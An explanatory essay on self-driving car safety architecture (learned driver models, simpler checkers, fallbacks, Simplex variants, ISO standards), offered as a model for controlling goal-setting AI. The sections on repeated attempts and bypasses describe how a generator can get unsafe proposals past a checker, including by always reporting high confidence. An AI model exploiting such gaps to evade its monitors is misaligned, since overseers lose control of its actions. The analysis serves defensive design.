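# Self-driving car safety architecture as a model for separating high-stakes control from goal-setting AI

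## How a self-driving car is divided and how its parts are assured

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions such as a mapped city or dry weather. Such cars already carry paying passengers. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles.

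Much of the driving skill in these cars comes from machine learning, and nobody can yet verify a large learned program the way an engineer verifies a brake valve. Many developers therefore divide the system into three parts and make a separate safety argument for each. A driver model, which is complex and usually learned, proposes how the vehicle should move. A separate, simpler checker evaluates each proposed action and can reject it. If the checker rejects an action or some part fails, a fallback takes over, which may do little more than stop the car. The same division is a candidate design for goal-setting AI, meaning systems that choose objectives or plans, in other settings where a bad action could do serious damage, such as a chemical plant or a company's bank account. How well it would transfer depends on easily overlooked details of the car.

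### From the kerb to the brakes

A car is doing 50 km/h down a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024), the record of an expert seminar, describes the general pattern of such machines as "sense-understand-decide-act". Car engineers usually divide this process into more steps.

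First, cameras collect light, lidar units time the reflections of their own laser pulses, and radar measures range and speed. The resulting images, point clouds and radar returns don't identify any objects. Perception turns this data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian with a position, a velocity and a confidence figure. Localisation uses satellite positioning and other sensor data to place the car on a map. Prediction uses the object list to estimate what will happen in the next few seconds, perhaps an 80 per cent chance that the pedestrian keeps walking and a 20 per cent chance that she steps back. Planning uses the objects, predictions, map and route to produce a trajectory, which is a series of positions, each with a time and a speed. In this case, the trajectory keeps the car in its lane and stops it short of the pedestrian. Control compares the trajectory with the car's actual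 motion and issues commands for steering angle and brake force many times a second. The brake actuators turn the brake commands into pressure on the discs.

At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. If the whole chain takes half a second to respond, the car travels 7 metres before the brakes engage and another 14 under firm braking. It stops with about 4 metres to spare, and a further 0.3 seconds of delay anywhere in the chain would use up nearly all of that margin.

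*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) lists faults for each part of the chain and ways to detect them. A sensor can send messages at an irregular rate, miss an object or report one that isn't there. Perception can build a wrong picture of the street, planning can choose a path that ends in a collision, and a control command can take the car off the road. The processors running these parts can also freeze or corrupt their memory. A frozen processor can be detected because it stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, and error-correcting codes catch corrupted memory. But for nearly every error in perception, prediction and planning, the remedy is comparison with a second, separate driving channel. Much of the case for a checker is that a wrong prediction arrives on time and in the right format, with no visible sign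 of a fault.

End-to-end driving uses one network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into a path or commands. This removes most of the boundaries between these stages, so engineers have fewer places to attach a monitor.

### How far a car sets its own goals

J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving decisions into strategic, tactical and operational. Strategic decisions are about whether to travel, when, where to and by what route. Tactical decisions are choices of manoeuvre, such as changing lane, overtaking or giving way. Operational decisions are the split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that carry out a manoeuvre. J3016 groups the tactical and operational functions together as the "dynamic driving task" and leaves the choice of destinations and waypoints outside it. The draft United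 Nations regulation on automated driving follows the same boundary. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes an active system as performing the full tactical and operational functions.

(J3016 is better known for its levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, which measure something else: how much of the driving task the machine performs and who steps in when it cannot go on. At level 3 a person must take over on request. At level 4 the system copes alone, within its stated conditions. Level 5 drops the conditions.)

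The car sets short-lived goals in service of a destination someone else chose. The passenger who typed in "railway station" made the strategic decision. The car makes tactical decisions, such as stopping for the pedestrian instead of steering round her. Each of these sets a small goal that lasts for seconds, like getting into the left lane before the junction or letting a cyclist clear. Engineers and training data determine how the car weighs progress against comfort and caution, and the car does not revise that weighting during the trip. Dispatch software tells an empty robotaxi where to go, which automates part of the strategic level too, but that software is outside the driving task and can send the car little more than an address.

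The one exception is when a car cannot continue its trip, and its goal changes from reaching the destination to stopping safely. Even then, the designers specified the change in advance.

As the term is used for AI generally, a driver model is a goal-setting system only in a limited sense. It chooses means from a small family of manoeuvres, over short horizons. By contrast, a software agent instructed to raise a firm's revenue may work for days through subgoals that nobody listed beforehand. The driver model is also easier to check because its output is always a path through space, whatever its subgoal, and a handful of physical quantities determine whether that path is dangerous. The checker can therefore assess a move into the left lane without information about its purpose.

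### Grades, splits and safety cases

Separate assurance means that each part has its own requirement, argument and evidence. In cars, the main standard for this is ISO 26262, an international standard that covers hazards caused by malfunctions, whether random hardware faults or software mistakes. Engineers list the ways a function could fail dangerously and rate each one on three scales: how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the people involved could still avert harm. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The worst rating on every scale gives D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one.

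For the car in the street, the dangerous failure is not braking for a person in its path. This failure rates D because the injury could be fatal, city cars meet pedestrians all the time, and with nobody at the wheel there is hardly anyone to avert the harm. With an attentive driver, who would usually brake in time, the same failure might rate C, so removing the driver raises the standard that the machinery has to meet.

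A grade sets requirements for both the design and the development process. For grade D hardware, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation. For software, the grade prescribes how rigorously the team must specify, review and test, but sets no target failure rate. The prescribed methods fit a learned driver model poorly because they rely on an engineer being able to trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers use only test evidence to argue that learned components are safe, and that there is no established framework for arguing from the development process.

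ASIL decomposition gets around this problem by letting engineers split a strict requirement between two elements, provided that each could meet the requirement by itself and that the two are sufficiently independent. A grade D requirement may become two elements at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one with no safety grade, labeled "QM" for quality management. The last split matters most here because it allows a driver model that nobody can certify, as long as a checker beside it meets the full grade D requirement. Fu and colleagues note that higher-graded elements cost more to develop, so manufacturers want as few of them as possible.

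This arrangement depends on the parts being independent. ISO 26262 distinguishes independence from a weaker condition, freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element cannot spread into another and break a safety requirement there. For example, if the driver model and the checker share a processor, a memory leak in the driver model could slowly starve the checker of computing time. Engineers can prevent this with protected memory, guaranteed time slots or separate chips. Independence also rules out common-cause failure, where one fault or condition defeats both elements at once without either affecting the other. Possible causes include a shared power supply, fog, and training two networks on the same pictures. Partitioning the computer does not protect against fog. The seminar participants warned against claiming diversity without proof that the parts are dissimilar,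 and they listed common-cause failures among redundant learned components as an open research problem.

ISO 26262 also doesn't cover hazards that arise when nothing breaks. For example, the pedestrian might be carrying a large sheet of plywood, with the low sun behind her. The camera and processor work and the network runs as its developers left it, but it fails to detect her. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses hazards of this kind, along with foreseeable misuse. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such errors, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and keep searching for unknown triggers. These hazards are arguably the larger part of the problem for learned perception, but the standard that covers them is less definite. Troubitsyna and colleagues call ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning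 and point out that it gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

A safety case brings these parts together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in a given city. Supporting claims cover detection, the checker, brake response and the remote staff, and each rests on tests, analyses or field data. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It sets out what the argument must address but doesn't prescribe an architecture or a number of test miles. It also calls for measurements in service that could show a claim to be false, so that a bad assumption about, say, how often people cross outside crossings is found before it kills someone. A long, well-organised safety case can still be wrong, and the seminar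 found no agreement on a common structure that would make cases easy to compare.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The rules require a safety case for the entire dynamic driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They are not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the draft regulation, No. 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

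### What happens when a part fails

A component is fail-silent if it shuts off its output once it detects a failure. This is usually enough for driver assistance, because when the lane-keeping function switches off, a chime sounds and the human goes on driving. In a car without a driver, shutting off the driving system could leave a 1.5-tonne vehicle coasting at 50 km/h with nothing controlling it. Such a car must be fail-operational, which means that after a failure it keeps driving, perhaps slowly and with fewer abilities, until it reaches a safe state.

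J3016 calls that state the minimal risk condition. It is a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" is relative to the circumstances. Stopping on a hard shoulder is less risky than stopping in a live lane, but a live lane may be the best that a car with failing sensors can manage. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the search for a safe stopping place could last several minutes. The fallback must be able to drive competently on its own for that long.

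Aircraft designers solve the problem with redundancy. The flight controls of the Boeing 777 use three full channels and a voter that follows the majority. Fu and colleagues consider that too expensive for cars and propose a series of progressively cheaper channels instead. The nominal channel does the ordinary driving. If it fails, a safety channel with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, on its own network, manoeuvres the car. Below that, an emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the car. The team modelled the switching logic formally and proved that it meets five safety requirements, including under some combinations of two or three simultaneous faults. The proof doesn't cover whether the safety channel's sensors and algorithms would detect a pedestrian.

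### The driver model and its checker

The pattern that combines these ideas is called doer/checker, commander/monitor or, in the terms used here, driver model and checker. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a clear version in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The driver model processes its sensor data and proposes a trajectory. In parallel, the checker uses its own, simpler perception to work out the free space, the area where the car can move without hitting anything. A small comparison block then tests whether the proposed trajectory lies entirely inside that free space. If it does, the block forwards the trajectory to the actuators. If not, the block sends nothing and a backup system takes over. The driver model has no other route to the brakes and steering, which is the simplest form of the no-bypass rule. Only the comparison block has to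 reach grade D. The checker's perception sits in a separate compartment with weaker assurance, on the expectation that it will be simpler and safer than the driver model's.

A checker can pass a dangerous path or refuse a safe one, and the second error can also cause harm. If the checker's coarser perception represents a pedestrian or a parked van as larger than it is, a safe trajectory may overlap the enlarged outline and make the car brake hard for no reason, which the driver behind may not expect. Frequent false alarms also put pressure on a company to loosen the checker or switch it off. Mehmed and colleagues propose that the checker send its estimate of free space to the driver model, which then plans only within the area that both have marked as free. Rides may become less comfortable because the car now keeps to the more cautious estimate. The exchange also creates a possible route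 for faults to pass from the checker to the driver model it checks. This risk is limited because taking the overlap of two areas can only remove space, so a faulty checker cannot lead a working driver model onto a dangerous path.

### Why test mileage does not settle the matter

A company would not need all this apparatus if it could drive the finished car for long enough and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that would take.

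Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Treat every mile as an independent trial, and write R for the chance of getting through one mile without a death, which at the human rate is 1 − 0.0000000109. The chance of n deathless miles in a row is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as the human average, a tester needs so many deathless miles that a car exactly at the human rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of the same clean record. That gives Rⁿ = 0.05, and so

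n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

Even with no deaths, a hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. If the cars' true fatality rate equalled the human one, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

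The result was not new even then. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list, points to two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, calls the work dated because later research has exposed further weaknesses in any verdict of "acceptably safe" that rests on such a calculation. One weakness is that the calculation assumes the car and the roads stay the same. Developers change their software all the time, and strictly speaking each new version must build its safety record from zero. Troubitsyna and colleagues mention that after a crash, a manufacturer may also be tempted to leave it out of the record by arguing that it was a freak event or that the next software build has fixed the cause.

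In 2016 the threshold looked out of reach, since Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the RAND figure. This total doesn't meet the test, which requires miles without a death by one unchanging system, because Waymo changed its cars and software over the years it covers. The evidence is much stronger for injuries, which happen often enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. However, the cars drove these miles after they had entered public service. Waymo describes the crash data as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness through its safety case.

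In theory, dividing the system into parts lets engineers support a safety claim without driving hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver model proposes a deadly path once in 100,000 miles and that the checker misses one such path in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, the car follows a deadly path once in 100 million miles, about the human fatality rate. Some 300,000 miles without a deadly proposal would support the first number at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could test the second by giving the checker about 3,000 dangerous paths, most of them in simulation, and seeing whether it catches every one.

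The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the parts fail independently. Suppose one deadly proposal in a hundred arises from something that also blinds the checker, such as fog or glare. The combined rate then rises to about one deadly path in 9 million miles, which is eleven times worse. If the separate tests of each part left out those conditions, their results would look the same as before.

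## Simplex: a learned controller behind a verified fallback

The estimate of one deadly path in 100 million miles required an error rate for the driver model. Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and others devised for industrial control, aims for a guarantee that holds however often the driver model errs. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from the problem of replacing software in a running plant when the new module may contain undiscovered errors. Simplex keeps an older, trusted controller ready to take over from the new one.

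Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A programmer has a fast sorting routine that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast routine works on the list through a small verified component, which lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. When the routine finishes, the component checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list. The fast routine can therefore affect how long the sorting takes but not whether the output is correct, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

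Nobody can look at a steering command and tell whether it is correct, as they could with a sorted list. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test and checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

### Safe now, and still recoverable

In Simplex, an advanced controller normally operates the system. It can be a neural network or anything else that performs well, and it corresponds to the driver model in a car. The fallback is a baseline controller built with simple, well-understood methods. The switching logic is the checker. It decides in every control cycle which controller is in control.

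*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) describes how designers set the switching rule. They define a safe region of states that respect the system's operating limits and exclude disasters such as collisions. Inside it they find a smaller recovery region, from which the baseline controller can always keep the system safe. The logic switches to the baseline controller at the edge of the recovery region.

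With the figures used earlier, a car driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary lorry needs 21 metres to stop. If it is still at that speed 20 metres from the lorry, it is in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything. But it has left the recovery region, and no fallback can prevent the crash. A checker that waited for an unsafe state would always act too late, because a moving car can't stop instantly.

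The advanced controller proposes a command perhaps ten times a second. The switching logic predicts where each command would leave the car one cycle later, allowing for the worst slope or road surface the design covers. If the predicted state lies in the recovery region, the command goes to the actuators. If not, the baseline controller takes over and brakes. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and give the rest "the benefit of doubt", so the logic does not assess whether a command is a good one.

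The safety argument works by induction. The system starts in the recovery region. Every command that passes the test keeps it there, and whenever a command fails, the baseline controller keeps it there, so the system never leaves. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works or how often it is wrong. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof, whereas they couldn't rely in the same way on test miles recorded with the old one.

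The argument also works for components that nobody could ever verify. Sha gives the example of a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient may press it at the wrong time or far too often, and the infusion pump has to be safe anyway.

Engineers still have to verify the simple parts and the system around them. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the baseline controller or the switching logic. Both must run on time and work correctly under every fault the design allows for. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes one way to prevent corruption on a single chip. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated ones, runs the learned components in one domain and the safety-critical functions in another.

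The fallback also reduces performance. The Boeing 777 has two sets of control software. Boeing developed the normal controller for this aircraft and based the secondary one on the 747, whose control laws had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary one is stable, so it is restricted even on flights where it makes no mistakes.

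*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the pattern to a car under the name Simplex-Drive. The advanced controller was trained with reinforcement learning, and the baseline controller avoids velocities that would lead to a collision. In simulated lane changes through dense traffic, the car stayed safe even when the learned controller began to act unsafely.

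### A stored escape plan

Finding the recovery region is often the hardest part. If a system's motion and limits follow linear equations, engineers can compute a baseline controller and a switching rule together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for nonlinear systems.

Black-Box Simplex is a variant that does not need a verified baseline controller. Instead, the checker always stores a complete escape plan, a sequence of commands that it has already tested. In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds further commands that should bring the system to lasting safety, such as pulling over and stopping. The checker simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays within its limits throughout, and would stay there if it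 repeated the last command forever, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If the sequence fails or the simulation takes too long, the checker keeps the old one. Either way, the vehicle carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct. They also prove a property called transparency, which means that the advanced controller stays in command throughout if it always leaves recovery possible and the other controller and the checker work as well as they possibly could. Safety alone would be too easy to achieve, since a checker could satisfy it by rejecting every new plan.

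In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle to opposite sides. The checker fell back on a stored plan ten times, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units to each other, just outside the limit of 1.7. Another simulation had F-16 fighters converging on a point, with a baseline controller built from neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system for drones. With only the networks in control, two of three aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex with a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. When fifteen aircraft crossed, they formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet.

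The checker also interfered less with the planes' flight than the networks did. In a case with four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the planes on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them fly nearly straight and pass 1,600 feet apart.

These guarantees depend on an accurate model of everything that moves. The checker could simulate all fifteen aircraft because it had the planned commands for each, but it would have no such commands for pedestrians on a city street.

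### Evidence from the driver model

A checker also relies on perception to locate objects. Jackson and colleagues point out that Simplex gives the controller a safe counterpart, but its safety argument still has to trust perception. In a car, perception is more complicated than control and usually relies on large neural networks.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that giving the checker a simple perception system of its own can work. A good checker should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is danger, and catch danger across a wide range of conditions. Intervening at the right times takes sophisticated perception, which makes verification impractical. In snow, for instance, a lidar checker with no filter brakes for snowflakes on an empty road. A crude filter may remove a fallen branch along with the flakes, and a good filter is complicated.

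Their alternative, Certified Control, requires the driver model to submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The driver model does the difficult work of finding the action and the evidence for it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The sensor digitally signs its readings, so the driver model can select among them but can't fabricate any.

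The certificate for driving straight on is a set of lidar points. Each point records a reflection from somewhere ahead, which is physical evidence that the line from the sensor to that spot is clear. The checker confirms that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole cross-section of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough. Any obstacle taller and wider than those gaps would have blocked some of the lines. The driver model may use any algorithm to leave out reflections from snowflakes. If it wrongly leaves out the points on a branch, the certificate has a hole where the branch is, and the checker rejects it.

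The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted certificates despite the confetti and rejected them when the team made the controller filter out the cables. The checker has 32 lines of code, which the team verified by hand, and the controller has 2,162. All but 98 of the controller's lines come from two general-purpose libraries, so the comparison reflects how much code the proof can ignore more than how much the team had to write. A controller with learned perception would be far larger, but the checker could in principle stay the same.

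The certificate cannot distinguish a rock from a paper bag of the same size, because both leave the same gap in its points. A tall, very thin object can fit between the points and go undetected. If a bug in the driver model makes the certificate invalid, the car will stop even when the road is clear. The method also requires a driver model that can produce evidence for its decisions, which is difficult for an end-to-end network.

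### What lidar is guaranteed to detect

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the checker its own perception and made that perception verifiable by requiring much less of it. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is ahead and how far away it is, but not whether it is a van or a cow. The team focused on missed obstacles because these recur in the fatal crashes with public investigation reports.

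Their checker uses Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that involves no machine learning. A lidar on the roof sends out a stack of beams at fixed angles. On a flat road, the spots where successive beams land are level with each other. When a beam hits an upright surface instead, the line from the previous spot turns upwards, and the algorithm marks an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. Geometry then gives the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance. The researchers simplify this to a straight line: detection is certain if

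y ≥ kx + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and its mounting. For the lidar in a public Waymo dataset, the exact bound stays below half a metre in height out to the full range of 75 metres. At that range, the obstacle must also be at least 17 centimetres wide.

This bound leads to a speed limit. If the checker is certain to detect an obstacle D metres away, and the car responds within L seconds and then brakes at a metres per second squared, it can stop in time at any speed up to

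v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

The obstacle in the team's simulation was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and a response time of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to a D of about 21 metres, so the guarantee ends well short of the simulated lidar's 100-metre range.

Bad weather shortens the range further. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth, here 10 metres, which would lower the speed limit to about 44 km/h. Dense fog cuts it to 1 metre, which is closer than the point where the lowest beam reaches the road, so the roof lidar provides no guarantee.

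Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data, in which 7,565 labelled objects posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to badly drawn labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces. They counted no real misses, though this depends partly on their own judgement. In simulation, they made the driver model miss a vehicle in the road. Below the speed limit, the protected car did as well as one that braked from the first moment.

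The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, obstacles moving away from the car, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

### Lane information for the checker

Perception Simplex can only respond to a missed obstacle with a full stop. It also has no information about lanes, so it may brake for something that is near the car's path but not in it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops by letting the driver model exchange information with the safety layer, which contains the checker and the fallback.

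Their action-selection algorithm lets the driver model revise a rejected action once. The safety layer tests each proposed action against its constraints and allows it if it complies. If the action fails, the safety layer sends back the constraints, such as the position of an obstacle that the driver model missed. The driver model uses that information to compute a new action, and the safety layer tests it again. If the new action also fails, the safety layer applies its own safe action, controlled braking.

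The proof that the chosen action is always safe is short because it assumes most of what it needs. It assumes that the test never passes an unsafe action. It also assumes that the car starts in a state where the safety layer has a safe action available, and that this action leads to another such state, as with the recovery region. Finally, the car must stay within the conditions of the lidar guarantee, with working sensors and stationary obstacles.

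Information flowing from the driver model to the safety layer is riskier, and Bansal and colleagues read standards such as ISO 26262 as forbidding this flow when the information comes from unverifiable machine learning. The researchers allow it if the learned function and the driver model's obstacle detector don't feed into each other. Lane detection meets this condition. A learned step that prepares data for the obstacle detector doesn't, because a single fault there could make the detector miss a lorry and mislead the safety layer about the same lorry. They also exclude functions that use the detector's output, such as the planner, because their analysis doesn't cover information that travels in a loop.

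In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses lane information to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane and ignore the rest. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, so the formal guarantee is no weaker than before. But the risk outside the guarantee rises. In an invented example, a lane error endangers the car 20 per cent of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the paper's formulas give a 92 per cent chance of danger with no safety layer, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 56 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. The two detectors may well fail together when they use the same camera and lidar data, but they are still independent under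 the paper's definition.

The team tested the two directions of communication separately, because the end-to-end network in its main simulator can't accept constraints. It ran each design ten times in each of two situations, on roads without traffic. With an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, only the unprotected network crashed, and it did so in all ten runs. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, no version crashed, but the unprotected network finished its route in all ten runs, Perception Simplex in one and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In another simulator, whose planner does accept constraints, the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. Nobody has yet reported a test of both directions together in one system.

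### What repeated attempts do to a checker

Many learned planners generate far more than two candidates, one after another, and use the first that passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how this affects a checker with a statistical error rate. Their results apply to any "generator" of proposals, including learned driving policies and language-model planners.

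Suppose that a checker wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and that the car is in a situation where every proposal is unsafe. The probability that at least one of ten independent proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. After 50 proposals, it is 0.92. In general, with an error rate α and k independent attempts, it is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Repeatedly submitting varied proposals is enough to get an unsafe one through, even if the driver model isn't trying to defeat the checker.

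How much repeated attempts raise the probability of passing a dangerous proposal depends on how the checker's errors are related. If the checker is either wrong about every proposal or right about every one, the probability stays at 0.05. If its errors never coincide, the probability reaches 0.50 after ten attempts and 1 after twenty. Even the much better hypothetical checker in the earlier mileage estimate, which missed one dangerous path in 1,000, would pass at least one of 50 independent dangerous paths about 5 per cent of the time.

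The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions. The checker uses its own observations to compute every action it will permit, and the error rate becomes the chance that this set contains any unsafe action. ("Unsafe" here includes actions that would put the fallback out of reach, so an unsafe action doesn't always end in an accident.) A driver model that keeps proposing actions may eventually find an unsafe one in the set, but if the set contains none, it can never get one through. Wan and colleagues prove that controlling the chance of a set containing an unsafe action is both necessary and sufficient to limit the chance of executing an unsafe proposal for every possible driver model, including one designed to defeat the checker.

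To build the set, the checker can estimate a range of possible states of the world and permit only the actions that are safe in all of them. If it estimates that a stationary obstacle is 20 to 26 metres ahead, it permits only actions that would let the car stop within 20 metres. Deriving the permitted actions from the range with a fixed calculation adds no statistical risk. The remaining risks are that the true state falls outside the range and that the engineers' proof about the fallback is wrong.

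The range has to hold for the whole trip and for all the measured quantities together. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a one-in-a-million risk at each decision can add up to a 3.6 per cent risk over the hour. If thirteen estimates are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all thirteen are right together only 51 per cent of the time.

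Classic Simplex is a special case of this theory, with one proposal per cycle, a fully known state and a fixed switching rule. Certified Control also withstands repeated attempts, because no matter how many selections of lidar points the driver model submits, none will fill the hole left by a large enough obstacle.

The theorem depends on the no-bypass rule, under which the actuators carry out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. If the driver model can reach the actuators directly even 1 per cent of the time, the checker has no influence over that 1 per cent. The checker's own rules can also create a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a shortcut that waives certification whenever the driver model reports high confidence. A driver model that always reports high confidence would then never be checked. Their theory covers one checker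 on one path to the actuators, and the risk calculation would need reworking for a system with several checkers on separate paths.

### When two situations look the same

Certifying a set of actions doesn't help a checker that can't tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Take the rock and the paper bag. Driving on is safe if the object is a bag and unsafe if it is a rock. Let α be the chance that the checker certifies an unsafe action when the object is a rock, and β the chance that it fails to permit driving on when the object is a bag. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the available observations distinguish the two. It is 0 if a rock and a bag produce the same readings equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same reading. (In statistics, δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions.) Wan and colleagues prove that

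α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In front of a rock, the probability that the checker permits driving on is at most α. The checker's decision depends only on what it observes, and no pattern of observations differs in probability by more than δ between a rock and a bag. In front of a bag, the probability that it permits driving on is therefore at most α + δ. By the definition of β, that probability is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ. Rearranging gives the result, α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

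With lidar alone, a rock and a bag of the same shape give a δ of 0. A checker that permits driving into at most 1 per cent of rocks must therefore block driving into at least 99 per cent of bags. If adding a camera raises δ to 0.9, the same limit for rocks still requires blocking at least 9 per cent of bags. No decision rule using the same observations can lower these minimums.

A car can still operate safely under this kind of uncertainty. Its designers can exclude one of the possibilities beforehand, for example by restricting the car to a road that staff keep clear of debris. Or the car can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as steering around the object. If no action is safe in both cases, the fallback takes over.

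### Safe driving that ruins the mission

The checkers described so far protect the vehicle and whatever is near it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that pass these checks but still defeat the purpose of the trip. A planner might skip a required checkpoint, drive smoothly into a restricted area, or choose a route that uses up the fuel before the car reaches its goal, all without coming close to a collision.

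The checker has an explicit description of the mission that lists the required checkpoints, the goal, the restricted areas and the remaining fuel budget. Before allowing a command, it predicts the vehicle's movement and the mission's progress several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any predicted step would be unsafe or make the mission impossible to complete. After a rejection, the fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

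The researchers put faults into the planner's commands and ran each design 108 times in simulation. Without a checker, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. An adapted version of Simplex-Drive, the design by Chen and colleagues, also completed 44 per cent and detected none of the mission faults, because its rules cover only driving safety. With the mission-level checker, the car completed 73 per cent. In a smaller test where a learned driving policy issued the commands, the mission-level checker raised the success rate from 28 to 75 per cent.

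Predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52 to 72 per cent, but predicting eight steps raised it only to 73 per cent.

This kind of checker comes closer to evaluating goals, but only goals that somebody has written down. Here, four items define the whole mission. If a planner satisfied all four but failed the passenger in some other way, the checker would have no basis for rejecting its plan.

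The fallback was the weaker part. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, it took over but couldn't prevent the failure, while late or missing detection contributed to only nine. In 24 of the 30, ordinary driving safety also failed, often in dense traffic. Slowing down in lane can prevent some collisions, but it can't return the car to a checkpoint it has already missed.

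## Mobileye: a safe-distance formula and two sensing channels

Most guarantees in the Simplex family cover stationary obstacles or vehicles whose planned commands the checker already has. In ordinary traffic, a car can only estimate what other drivers plan to do. In 2017, Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras, chips and software to carmakers, published a safety model for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

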